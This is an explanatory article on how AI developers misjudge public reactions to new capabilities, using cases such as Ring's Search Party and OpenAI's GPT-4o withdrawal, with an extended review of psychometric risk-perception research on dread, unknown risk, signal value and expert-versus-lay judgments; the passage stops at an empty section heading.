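# Whether and why AI developers misjudge public reactions to new capabilities

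## Three ways a developer can misjudge the public

Critics often accuse artificial intelligence (AI) developers of misjudging public reactions, and some developers admit that a reaction surprised them. In February 2026, Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, ran a Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party, a feature that uses AI to spot lost dogs on neighbours' cameras. The advertisement provoked an outcry about mass surveillance. Ring's chief executive, Jamie Siminoff, told David Pogue in *The Ring Super Bowl Ad* that the company had emailed tens of millions of customers about the feature months earlier and heard no complaints.

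Some writers accuse the industry as a whole. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, wrote that only AI executives had not noticed the public's hostility. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, described an industry that adds generative AI to every product by reflex. It is hard to tell which mistake these writers mean. Wilkins quoted Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who found it surprising that the talk from many AI developers is "so filled with doom". That remark is about other developers and doesn't show what Zuckerberg thinks the public believes. Wilkins also complained that executives treat the hostility as a loss of trust that better messaging can repair, but an executive trying to win back trust must already know that people are unhappy.

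"Misjudging the public" can mean at least three things:

- **Difference in evaluation:** insiders and the public rate the same capability differently.
- **Error about opinion:** insiders are wrong about what the public thinks.
- **Error about behaviour:** insiders are wrong about what the public will do.

### Insiders, the public and backlash

Insiders are people who build or research AI. They include chief executives, company engineers and university professors, who may have little in common. The salaries of company staff, and often their shares, depend on the product. Most studies of insiders have sampled academics, so their results may not apply to the people who decide on a release.

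An AI company may know that some users grow attached to a model and still guess badly how many do, or how strongly. That could be true of OpenAI, which launched its GPT-5 models in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many users of its chatbot ChatGPT liked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath (2025), in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, that the "level of attachment" people had to the old model was surprising. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted after the launch that the company had been tracking such attachment for about a year. His post came up in Turley's interview, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*. People in the same company may also hold different opinions.

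The public is everyone else, which in most surveys means the adults of one country. It includes people who use a product, people who never will, and organised groups with something at stake. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI released its video app Sora in autumn 2025, the app went to the top of Apple's App Store almost at once, while copyright complaints piled up. The people downloading it were presumably mostly not the ones complaining.

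A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding a dog in video footage. A release makes a capability available to people outside the company, or changes or withdraws one that they already have. The public may react later, as it did with Ring's Search Party, which the company had announced the September before the advertisement.

A backlash is public opposition that leads to a reversal, lost users, a lawsuit, a protest or a restriction. Complaints without such consequences do not count. In a clear case from July 2026, Meta dropped a tool that could generate images from public Instagram accounts three days after launching it, following privacy criticism from a Hollywood union and others, as Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. A Google case from later that month is less clear. The company removed a tool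 for generating satellite images from Google Earth a day after unveiling it, saying that users were sharing images that appeared to break its rules, according to Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). That makes the removal a response to misuse at least as much as to opposition.

A backlash can also lead a developer to give up something other than the capability that provoked it. Ring kept Search Party but gave up a partnership with Flock Safety, a company that sells surveillance technology to police. Fortune's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) noted that Search Party had nothing to do with Flock. A count of withdrawn features alone would miss this case.

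### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, one person runs the developer, so the company has a single opinion. The developer rates the risk of a new capability at 20 on a scale from 0 (no risk) to 100 (extreme risk), while the public's average rating is 35. This 15-point gap is a difference in evaluation, and neither side has yet misjudged the other's opinion. One side may be wrong about the risk, or neither may be, because the developer considered the chance of injury while the public also considered who agreed to bear it.

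A developer who predicts that the public's rating will be 34 is off by one point. This developer understands the public quite well but disagrees with it. A developer who predicts 22 is off by 13 points and has misjudged public opinion, perhaps by assuming that other people see the capability much as insiders do.

Then the product goes on sale, and people buy it and do not protest, whatever the ratings were. The developer who predicted 22, and who expected good sales and no trouble, was wrong about opinion but right about behaviour. The developer who predicted 34 was right about opinion, but might have wrongly expected a protest and held the product back unnecessarily.

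| Invented case | Developer's own rating | Developer's guess at the public's rating | Public's actual rating | Developer expects | Public does | What the developer got wrong about the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 34 | 35 | Buys | Buys | Nothing |
| B | 20 | 22 | 35 | Buys | Buys | Opinion |
| C | 20 | 34 | 35 | Protests | Buys | Behaviour |
| D | 20 | 22 | 35 | Buys | Protests | Opinion and behaviour |
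| E | 35 | 20 | 35 | Buys | Buys | Opinion |

In case E, the developer and the public evaluate the capability the same way. Both are worried about it, but the developer wrongly assumes that hardly anyone else is.

A developer can guess the average reaction correctly and still be unprepared, because the average doesn't show how opinion is spread. If 100 people all rate a capability at 35, the mood is mild unease. If 80 rate it at 20 and 20 rate it at 95, the average is still 35, but a fifth of them think it is close to the worst it could be. A developer who guessed 34 would be one point off in both cases, but a protest would be much less surprising in the second.

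The withdrawal of GPT-4o partly fits this pattern. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* quotes Altman saying that users with intense, one-sided relationships to a model were "a very small percentage", but it calls the response the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Altman also said that revenue from OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build on its models, roughly doubled in the 48 hours after the launch. But that service's buyers are mostly businesses and programmers, while the complaints came from chatbot users, so the figure is weak evidence that the people who complained kept buying.

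Developers also both underestimate and overestimate changes in behaviour. Before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, some OpenAI staff bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a report quoted by Willison (2023), but the product passed a million users within five days. TechSpot reported that in August 2026 Altman admitted the opposite mistake, saying that people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way, so "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". Both mistakes concern uptake, meaning how many people start using something and how fast. A company can forecast uptake badly but anger well, or the reverse.

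### Scales, correlations, samples and experiments

Studies of these misjudgments use a few tools, including the rating scale in the worked example. People place an item on a line from 0 to 100 with labelled ends, and researchers compare the averages. People may use the scale differently, so an engineer's 20 and a retired teacher's 20 may not stand for the same degree of worry. Results also depend on which answers a question offers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys about AI, all of which found more negative views than positive ones. He noted that when a question offers a middle answer, many people choose it (37% in one case) and fewer report a positive view.

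A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. It runs from −1 (one falls in proportion as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (they rise together in proportion). Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one set that can be accounted for by a straight-line relation with the other, which is about half for a correlation of 0.7.

Correlations are easy to misread as agreement. In another invented example, insiders rate the risk of five capabilities at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the public rates them at 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65. The correlation is a perfect +1, but the public rates every capability 15 points riskier. If the public's ratings are reversed, to 65, 55, 45, 35 and 25, the average gap is still 15 points, but the correlation is −1, and the capabilities that worry insiders most worry the public least. A study therefore needs to report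 both the correlation and the average gap to show how the two groups differ. A correlation between how unfamiliar a technology seems and how risky people think it is also does not show that the unfamiliarity causes the worry.

Who answers matters as much as what the researchers ask. In a probability sample the researchers choose people at random, for instance by mailing randomly selected addresses, and so the results generalise to the whole population within a margin they can calculate. For a percentage near 50 that margin is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of people. With 1,397 people, the size of one of the polls that Roser used, it comes to 2.6 percentage points. With 100 people it is nearly 10. (Weighting the answers to match the population usually widens it somewhat.)

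A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to reach, such as students, people at a conference, or members of a website who sign up to take surveys. Even in a large sample, the people who take part may differ from those who don't. Roser reports that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed in an opt-in online poll that the Holocaust is a myth, while the Pew Research Center got 3% when it put the question to a probability sample. A random sample of the people who build AI is also hard to get, because nobody outside the companies has a full list of their staff.

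A survey records what people say at one moment. In an experiment, researchers also assign people at random to see different versions of a description. Since chance alone decides who sees which version, a sizeable difference between the groups' answers is an effect of the wording. Siminoff told Pogue that, in hindsight, the advertisement should have dropped its graphic of beams spreading from house to house and instead told camera owners that they choose whether to respond. Ring could have tested that by showing each version to a random half of a sample. If the original had scored 48 for risk and the other version 36 (invented numbers again), the company would have known that the change lowered the risk score by 12 points, but not how many people would remove their cameras.

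### Which evidence bears on which mistake

Surveys that ask insiders and the public the same questions can show that the two groups evaluate a capability differently, provided that the wording matches and the samples are decent. Rating studies that cover many technologies at once can also show this. Neither can show that insiders misjudge public opinion, however large the gap, because nobody asked the insiders to predict the public's answers. Experiments on the public help explain why people rate a capability as they do and could improve forecasts of public opinion, but they don't measure what insiders believe.

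To detect errors about public opinion, researchers need insiders to predict the public's answers before seeing them, and then a probability sample to check the predictions against. Most of the available evidence instead comes from executives explaining themselves afterwards. IBNS's *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 backlash* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman conceded that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people cared about what they liked in GPT-4o. This is some evidence, since he admits a specific mistake. But such statements exist only for releases that went badly, and a company may find it more comfortable to say that it did not expect objections than that it expected them and went ahead.

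Sora shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a developer misjudged the public or expected the complaints. OpenAI launched it with a policy that required copyright holders to opt out, then reversed the policy within days, as Field (2025) reported in *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama*. Creative Bloq didn't believe OpenAI was surprised, given the lawsuits already under way over AI and copyright. A company that expected the complaints and planned to give way once they arrived would have acted in much the same way.

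The Ring case is better documented, because Siminoff described the evidence the company had before the advertisement ran, which was that several emails had drawn no response. The emails went to existing Ring camera owners, a convenience sample that probably leaned towards people at ease with cameras. Not replying to a marketing email doesn't express an opinion, and many recipients will not have opened it. If Ring took that silence for the public's opinion, this looks like an error about opinion that a modest survey of the general public might have caught.

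To show that a developer misjudged how the public would behave, we need a dated forecast and a count of what happened. The ChatGPT betting pool comes close to this, though we know of it through one employee's account. Altman's recollection, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, that he expected ChatGPT to do well "but not as well as it did" is weaker evidence, because he was speaking three years later and the result could have changed his memory of the forecast. Stan's examples, including the Google Earth and Instagram tools, are all features that companies withdrew or turned against. To estimate how often developers make this mistake, we would also need to know how many AI features came out that summer without anyone objecting.

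## How dread and unknown risk are measured

Public reactions puzzled the makers of other technologies long before they puzzled AI companies. By the early 1980s, fear of technology had "perplexed industrialists and regulators", according to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein. The three psychologists, who worked at Decision Research, and their colleagues developed the psychometric study, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers analyse the ratings statistically.

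### Starr's inference from behaviour

Their work began as a reply to Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 1969 tried to calculate how much risk society accepts. Starr assumed that trial and error had led society to a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. If so, data on existing industries and pastimes would show which trade-offs people find acceptable.

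Starr drew two conclusions from such figures. The first is that the risk people accept rises with about the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes about eight times the risk acceptable. The second is that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as eating food preservatives. Together, these imply that an involuntary activity would need about ten times the benefit of a voluntary one before people accepted the same risk from it, since 10³ is 1,000.

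The assumption about balance is the weak point. People may put up with a risk because they have never heard of it or because they have no alternative. A company makes much the same inference when it treats strong sales as public approval.

### Asking people directly

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues published the reply in 1978. They asked 76 people, recruited through the Oregon League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), about 30 activities and technologies ranging from bicycles to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans in 2013, keeping the tasks as close to the original as they could:

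1. Some participants judged only risk and others only benefit. The risk group considered the chance of dying, including indirect deaths such as those of miners who dig coal for power stations. They put the 30 items in order, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky.
2. Everyone then decided whether each risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gave the acceptable risk. In 2013 motor vehicles scored 50 for risk, and the risk group wanted them 7.9 times safer, which puts the acceptable level at about 6.3.
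3. Finally, everyone rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics, such as how voluntary the risk is, how new it is and how likely a mishap is to kill.

The instructions called this "a difficult, if not impossible, task" but compared it to voting on laws about handguns or nuclear power, where people also have to decide without all the facts.

In 1978 participants wanted more safety in half of their judgments and thought the present risk acceptable in 40%. These results count against Starr's idea that society had already found the right balance. The evidence for Starr's link between benefit and acceptable risk was somewhat stronger, with correlations of 0.42 in the group that had rated risks and 0.31 in the group that had rated benefits. But even the larger correlation explains less than a fifth of the variation, and Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant link in 2013. The Oregon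 team also concluded that voluntariness was one of several characteristics that affect which risks people accept, along with familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe.

### Thirty hazards, four groups

The Oregon team then gave the same list to more people. *Rating the Risks* compared League members, college students, members of the Active Club (a business and professional group) and a small panel of experts in risk assessment. Their most memorable disagreement was over two technologies that both involve radiation. In this table, rank 1 is the riskiest of the 30.

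| Group | Rank of nuclear power | Rank of X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 1 | 22 |
| College students | 1 | 17 |
| Active Club | 8 | 24 |
| Experts | 20 | 7 |

Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), a summary of the field in *Science*, made the ranking famous as a contrast between experts and laypeople. Critics have since disputed that contrast. The lay groups also disagreed with each other. The Active Club ranked nuclear power seven places lower than the League did, and considered pesticides and spray cans much safer than the other two lay groups did.

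The researchers had technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' risk ratings correlated so strongly with these estimates that the experts seemed to equate risk with expected deaths. Laypeople's ratings correlated with the estimates only moderately.

Laypeople gave answers fairly close to the technical figures when the researchers asked them to estimate how many people each hazard kills per year. But their ratings of risk differed from their own estimates of deaths as well as from the experts' ratings, so by "risk" they must have meant something more than deaths.

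Laypeople have only a rough idea of how many people die from each cause, though. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) described studies in which students and League members judged how often 41 causes of death occur. They usually knew which causes were the most and least common, but they overestimated rare ones and underestimated common ones. They thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, but stroke killed about 11 times as many.

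Death estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When researchers asked how many of every 100,000 people with influenza die, the average answer was 393. When they said that 80 million people catch it in a normal year and asked how many die, the average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. Laypeople's estimates are therefore more useful for ranking hazards than for estimating how many people they kill.

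Lay people's judgments of "risk" partly reflect the fear of a very bad year. Nearly 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. A government-commissioned study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in a given year. A later review concluded that the study had understated its own uncertainty. Fear of disaster explains much or all of the gap for nuclear power, but few of the other 29 hazards can cause a disaster on that scale.

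The nine characteristics accounted for much of the rest. The researchers could predict the League's and the students' risk ratings almost perfectly from how much people dreaded a hazard, how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and the groups' own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. None of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' ratings.

### From many scales to two factors

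People who rate a risk as voluntary also tend to rate it as controllable and well known, so the nine scales partly measure the same things. Factor analysis finds a smaller number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that account for most of the variation in the ratings.

Suppose people rate eight hazards on four scales from 1 to 7, with the average ratings below. The numbers are invented, but the Oregon team's analysis placed the hazards in the corresponding positions.

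| Hazard | Dreaded | Fatal | New | Unknown to those exposed | Average of first two | Average of last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| DNA technology | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Nerve gas | 7 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Commercial aviation | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Microwave ovens | 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Antibiotics | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1.5 | 6 |
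| Power mowers | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Bicycles | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The calculation starts from the correlations between the columns. "Dreaded" and "fatal" correlate at 0.89, and "new" and "unknown to those exposed" at 0.60. Every correlation between one of the first two scales and one of the last two is exactly zero. (Real data are never this tidy.)

The analysis then finds the weighted combination of scales that accounts for the most variation. Once each scale has the same spread, this is an equal mix of "dreaded" and "fatal". The next combination, which must be uncorrelated with the first, is an equal mix of "new" and "unknown". The first accounts for 47% of the variation in the four scales and the second for 40%, so two numbers per hazard preserve 87% of the variation. The last two columns of the table are simple approximations of those numbers. Plotting one against the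 other puts nuclear reactors in one corner and bicycles in the opposite one.

A scale's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. In the example, "dreaded" and "fatal" each load 0.97 on the first factor, and the other two scales each load 0.89 on the second. The computer produces only the loadings, and researchers name each factor by looking at which scales load heavily on it.

The best-known map, in Slovic's *Science* article, places 81 hazards according to their ratings on 18 characteristics. Its axes are the two factors:

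- **Dread risk** groups hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfair in who bears the risk and who benefits, and that they dread at a gut level. Hazards that seem to threaten future generations tend to score high too.
- **Unknown risk** groups hazards that people see as new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood, both by science and by those exposed.

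Some of the Oregon team's studies also produced a third factor, the number of people exposed. The two main factors kept appearing in studies with different people and different hazards. For example, splitting nuclear power into uranium mining, waste transport and reactor accidents hardly changed the result.

Their exact make-up has been less stable. Fox-Glassman and Weber printed the 1978 loadings beside their own from 2013. In the version below, each row is named for the high end of its scale, and the signs are adjusted to match.

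| Characteristic | 1978: unknown | 1978: dread | 2013: unknown | 2013: dread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
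| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

In 1978, dread and lack of control both loaded slightly more heavily on what later became the unknown factor than on the dread factor. The factors were then called "technological risk" and "severity". The 2013 pattern is closer to the one the Oregon team found in its later studies, and to the list above. Both samples were too small for a formal comparison, so some of the change may be noise. Still, anyone who reports that a new technology scores high on dread needs to say which scales went into the score.

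Hazards can also change position on the map. In 1978 nuclear power stood out on both factors. By 2013 it was still near the top for dread but only tenth of 30 on unknown risk. People ranked the 30 hazards by riskiness in much the same order in both years (correlation 0.83).

### What the factors predict

Dread predicts lay opinion better than unknown risk does. Slovic and colleagues reported that the higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier laypeople think it is, the more they want its risk reduced, and the more they want strict regulation to reduce it.

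Unknown risk is a weaker guide than dread. In the 2013 study, dread raised perceived risk, but hazards that people considered less well known got *lower* risk scores, by about the same amount per step. This is probably because the list included handguns and smoking, whose dangers are well known. When Fox-Glassman and Weber used all nine scales separately instead of the two factors, newer hazards did get higher risk scores, but with nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards, that result could easily be due to chance. Neither result supports a simple rule that unfamiliar things alarm people.

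These findings are mostly about averages. They help to explain why people in general consider nuclear power riskier than bicycles, but they may not explain why one person fears nuclear power more than a neighbour does. Slovic and colleagues checked this by reanalysing the ratings of 95 laypeople one hazard at a time. Perceived risk and the wish to reduce it correlated at 0.81 across hazards, but at an average of 0.43 across people judging the same hazard. Among people judging the same hazard, dread correlated with perceived risk at 0.20 or more for only 13 of the 30 hazards, and characteristics such as newness and control had almost no relationship with perceived risk.

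Some of this weakness comes from the method. Individual answers are noisy, and if everyone dreads nuclear power, dread cannot explain why some people fear it more than others. Gardner and colleagues got stronger results in 1982 by deliberately recruiting people who disagreed, from Sierra Club environmentalists to nuclear engineers. Even so, the factor maps are little help in identifying a strongly alarmed minority.

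### Risk, benefit and the affect heuristic

Perceived risk and perceived benefit had little systematic relationship across the 30 hazards in the 1978 study, and again almost none in 2013. One would expect people to see risky technologies as more beneficial on the whole, since society has little reason to keep something dangerous and useless. However, both studies had different people rate risk and benefit, and then averaged the answers.

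When the same person judges both risk and benefit, they often see something as less risky the more beneficial they think it is. Tiemann and Tiemann found in 1983 that some people, whom they called polarised, judged hazards this way. Others saw certain activities as both risky and highly beneficial, so averaging the two groups could easily hide the pattern.

Slovic and others later explained the inverse link with the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut based on affect, the good or bad feeling that a thing evokes. According to this account, people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from their overall feeling about it. Somebody who likes nuclear power, for example, concludes that it is both useful and safe.

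Finucane and colleagues tested the idea in 2000 and found that the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit grew stronger when people had to answer quickly, as it should if hurried people rely more on feeling. They also found that people who read only that a technology had large benefits tended to rate its risk lower. Information about risk alone affected perceived benefits in the same way.

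If the account is right, it should apply to insiders too. An engineer who likes a product could underrate its risks for the same reason that a critic overrates them, even if both know the same facts.

### Three Mile Island and signal value

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Nobody died at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancers. But the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more public opposition to nuclear power.

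Analysts at the time often modelled the social cost of an accident that kills N people as N^α, with α greater than 1 so that large accidents count for more. If α is 1.5, one accident that kills 100 people has a social cost of 1,000 units, while 100 accidents that kill one person each have a combined social cost of 100. Whatever the value of α, an accident that kills nobody has a social cost of zero, so no formula of this sort could have predicted what happened after Three Mile Island.

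Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein proposed that the accident mattered because it suggested that the people in charge did not understand reactors well enough to control them, and therefore that worse might follow. An event's signal value is the extent to which people take it as such a warning.

To test this, they first asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. Some were familiar mishaps, such as a bus skidding on ice, which reveals nothing new about buses. Others were possible signs of a wider problem, such as a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car model. The women's ratings of suffering and grief rose with the number of deaths. Their ratings of how worried they would be and how much effort should go into preventing a repeat rose with how informative the accident was and were unrelated to the number of deaths.

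A further study connected signal value to the factor map. Researchers asked 78 students how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning to society, for each of 30 hazards. The answers correlated 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk, and 0.92 with the best combination of the two. Because the two factors are uncorrelated, their squared correlations (0.34 for dread and 0.50 for unknown risk) add up to 0.84, about the square of 0.92. Unknown risk does little to predict how risky people think a hazard is, but it predicted how they would interpret a small accident better than dread did.

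The samples were small and the accidents were imaginary. The students' ratings of signal value also correlated at 0.94 with their ratings of how serious the accident was, so they may have barely distinguished between the two questions. Three Mile Island cannot be used to confirm the theory because it inspired the theory. Some of the nuclear industry's troubles also began before that accident. *Facts vs. Fears* describes a protest movement that had already caused costly delays to new plants.

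### Social amplification

Ratings of imaginary accidents also leave out how people hear about real ones. In 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected that psychometric studies ignored the social processes that determine which risks a society fears. Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988).

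They borrowed their central idea from communications theory, in which every transmitter strengthens some parts of a message and weakens others. For risk, the transmitters include scientists, regulators, journalists, activists and friends. Amplification happens in two stages:

- **Information:** people receive news of the event. Sheer volume of coverage can raise alarm even when the coverage is accurate, and so can public disputes between experts, dramatic language and strong associations, such as mushroom clouds with nuclear energy.
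- **Response:** people interpret the news through mental shortcuts, their values and the groups they belong to. They also judge its signal value, and they may come to avoid a place or product that has acquired a stigma.

The effects can then spread well beyond the people or company involved, like ripples on a pond. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers at first celebrated. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. Ring's loss of its partnership with Flock Safety after an advertisement about lost dogs looks like a small example of this.

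A response can even increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of operation.

The list of events likely to have high signal value includes some that involve no accident. An official's resignation on grounds of conscience may lead people to suspect that managers are hiding something. A regulator who announces that a contaminant is less dangerous than other everyday risks may seem not to care about the people drinking the water. Developers who try to reassure people with similar comparisons may give the same impression.

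Society can also weaken the signal that something is dangerous. Radon gas in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt kill many people but cause little public concern. "The Social Amplification of Risk" uses these examples, and it rejects the idea that experts know the true risk and the public distorts it, because an event's social consequences are part of the harm it does.

Kasperson and colleagues called their proposal a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it could ever predict specific reactions. That caution was justified, because the framework can fit almost any outcome by classing a large outcry as amplification and silence as attenuation. To forecast a backlash with it, someone would have to specify in advance which messages people will amplify and how strongly.

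## Whether experts and laypeople judge risk differently

The best-known lesson of the psychometric studies is that experts judge risk by statistics, while laypeople judge it by feeling. This lesson rests heavily on the Oregon team's ranking of 30 hazards, in which the experts' ratings correlated at 0.92 with technical estimates of yearly deaths, and the three lay groups' at 0.62, 0.56 and 0.50. Squaring these correlations shows that estimated deaths account for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only 25% to 38% in the laypeople's.

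Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, checked the claim against the nine studies that had compared the two groups. Besides the original panel, the experts were toxicologists (in two studies), nuclear, aquatic and computer scientists, scientists in general, loss-prevention managers in the North Sea oil industry, and analysts who rate the political riskiness of countries. Rowe and Wright found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or that they judge it more accurately.

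Most of the nine studies reported that experts saw less risk than the public, but Rowe and Wright objected that the experts also tended to differ from the laypeople in age, sex and education, all of which are associated with risk ratings. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) gives an example from a Dutch study of the millennium bug. Of the computer experts, 93% were men and 88% were highly educated, compared with 63% and 41% of the laypeople, and the experts were ten years younger on average. If men generally see less risk than women, a mostly male panel will give lower risk ratings even if its expertise has no effect.

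The evidence on accuracy was even thinner. Only the 30-hazard study had compared both groups' ratings with real death rates, and it used 15 experts. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, doubt that anyone could be an expert on hazards as varied as mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. They also point out that experts and laypeople gave similar answers when asked directly how voluntary, controllable or severe each hazard was. The groups may have differed mainly in how they interpreted the word "risk".

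For a developer, the demographic objection matters less for predicting the public's reaction than for explaining it. If a company's engineers are mostly young, male and highly educated, they may see its products differently from the public, whether the cause is their expertise or their demographics. But the cause affects what the company should do, because explaining the technology to the public won't close a gap that comes from demographics.

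### Underwriters and helicopter pilots

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, tried to test expertise more fairly. They compared life-insurance underwriters, who assess applicants' chances of dying for a living, with university students. The researchers avoided the word "risk" and asked for frequencies: how likely people are to die from a condition, and how likely they are to die from it if they already have it. Participants estimated these directly and also compared pairs of conditions, judging which was deadlier and how many times deadlier it was.

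The underwriters and the students both put the conditions in roughly the right order, but both overestimated the chances of dying and underestimated how much deadlier one condition was than another. The underwriters judged the ratios between conditions slightly better, but their direct estimates were no better than the students'.

Wright and his colleagues explain this by "learnability", or whether a job supplies the data and feedback people need to improve. Weather forecasters soon find out whether it rained, and their probability estimates are very good. An underwriter's mistake may come to light only 20 years into a policy, and senior underwriters train juniors by comparing the juniors' judgments with their own. People must also pay attention to feedback. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one study they were no better than other people at judging how often certain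 hands come up.

Developers get fast feedback on public reactions, but only to what they release. A company that shelves a feature for fear of protest never learns whether anyone would have protested. Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn described a waiter who neglects customers who look unlikely to tip, receives no tip and feels vindicated. Similarly, a developer that expects artists to be hostile, and so never consults them, could cause the hostility it expected.

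Experts judge risk somewhat better where feedback is good. Thomson and colleagues compared 36 experienced Turkish army helicopter pilots with 28 trainees. All were men with the same military education, but the experienced pilots were about 11 years older on average. A committee investigates each accident and sends a report to every unit, so pilots can learn from rare events.

The participants rated the risk of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The experienced pilots rated five of them significantly lower than the trainees did, including birdstrikes (30 against 46) and electrical failures (30 against 50). Three of the five, birdstrikes, electrical failures and lightning strikes, accounted for none of the recorded incidents. On average, an experienced pilot's ratings correlated with the actual frequencies at 0.29, and a trainee's at −0.04.

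A correlation of 0.29 is still low, partly because the pilots gave higher ratings to incidents they thought more likely to injure or kill, even when comparing equally common ones. Pilots with more flying hours also chose the riskier option more often in imaginary scenarios, such as overloading a helicopter to rescue four more people. Thomson and colleagues suggest that skill had made them overconfident.

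### Averages and individuals

Critics also dispute the other half of the standard claim, that feelings such as dread drive lay judgments. The most persistent is Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics. He found, as the Oregon team did in its own reanalysis, that the psychometric model explains average judgments much better than individual ones.

Models of perceived risk explain much more of the variation in average ratings than in individual answers. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, averaged 175 people's ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities from the Oregon team's data. Six risk characteristics, expected deaths and two measures of benefit together explained 82% of the variation in average perceived risk. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, estimated that the psychometric model explains only around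 20% of the variation in individual answers. *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* calls the higher figures a "statistical illusion".

An example with invented numbers shows how one set of ratings can produce both results. Suppose that the differences between hazards that everyone agrees on have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, that dread accounts for all of these differences, and that individual quirks add a variance of 4. Dread then accounts for 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variation in individual ratings. Averaging the ratings of 100 people mostly cancels out the quirks, reducing their variance to 4/100, or 0.04. Dread then accounts for 1/(1 + 0.04), or 96%, of the variation in the averages.

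Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, accept that averaging inflates these relationships. They reply to critics that most studies that stopped averaging also changed the question, from why some hazards seem riskier than others to why some people see more risk than others, so the low figures could come from either change. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) also concludes that the usual factors explain individual differences better than researchers had thought.

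Sjöberg's objection to the factors themselves is harder to answer. He argues that newness carries little weight and that adding a factor for how "unnatural" a risk seems improves the model considerably. Gregory and Mendelsohn's results support him on newness, which had no significant effect once they controlled for the other characteristics. The factors may also depend on which risks are studied. In *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), a study of several diseases, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for half of the risks.

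### Who employs the expert

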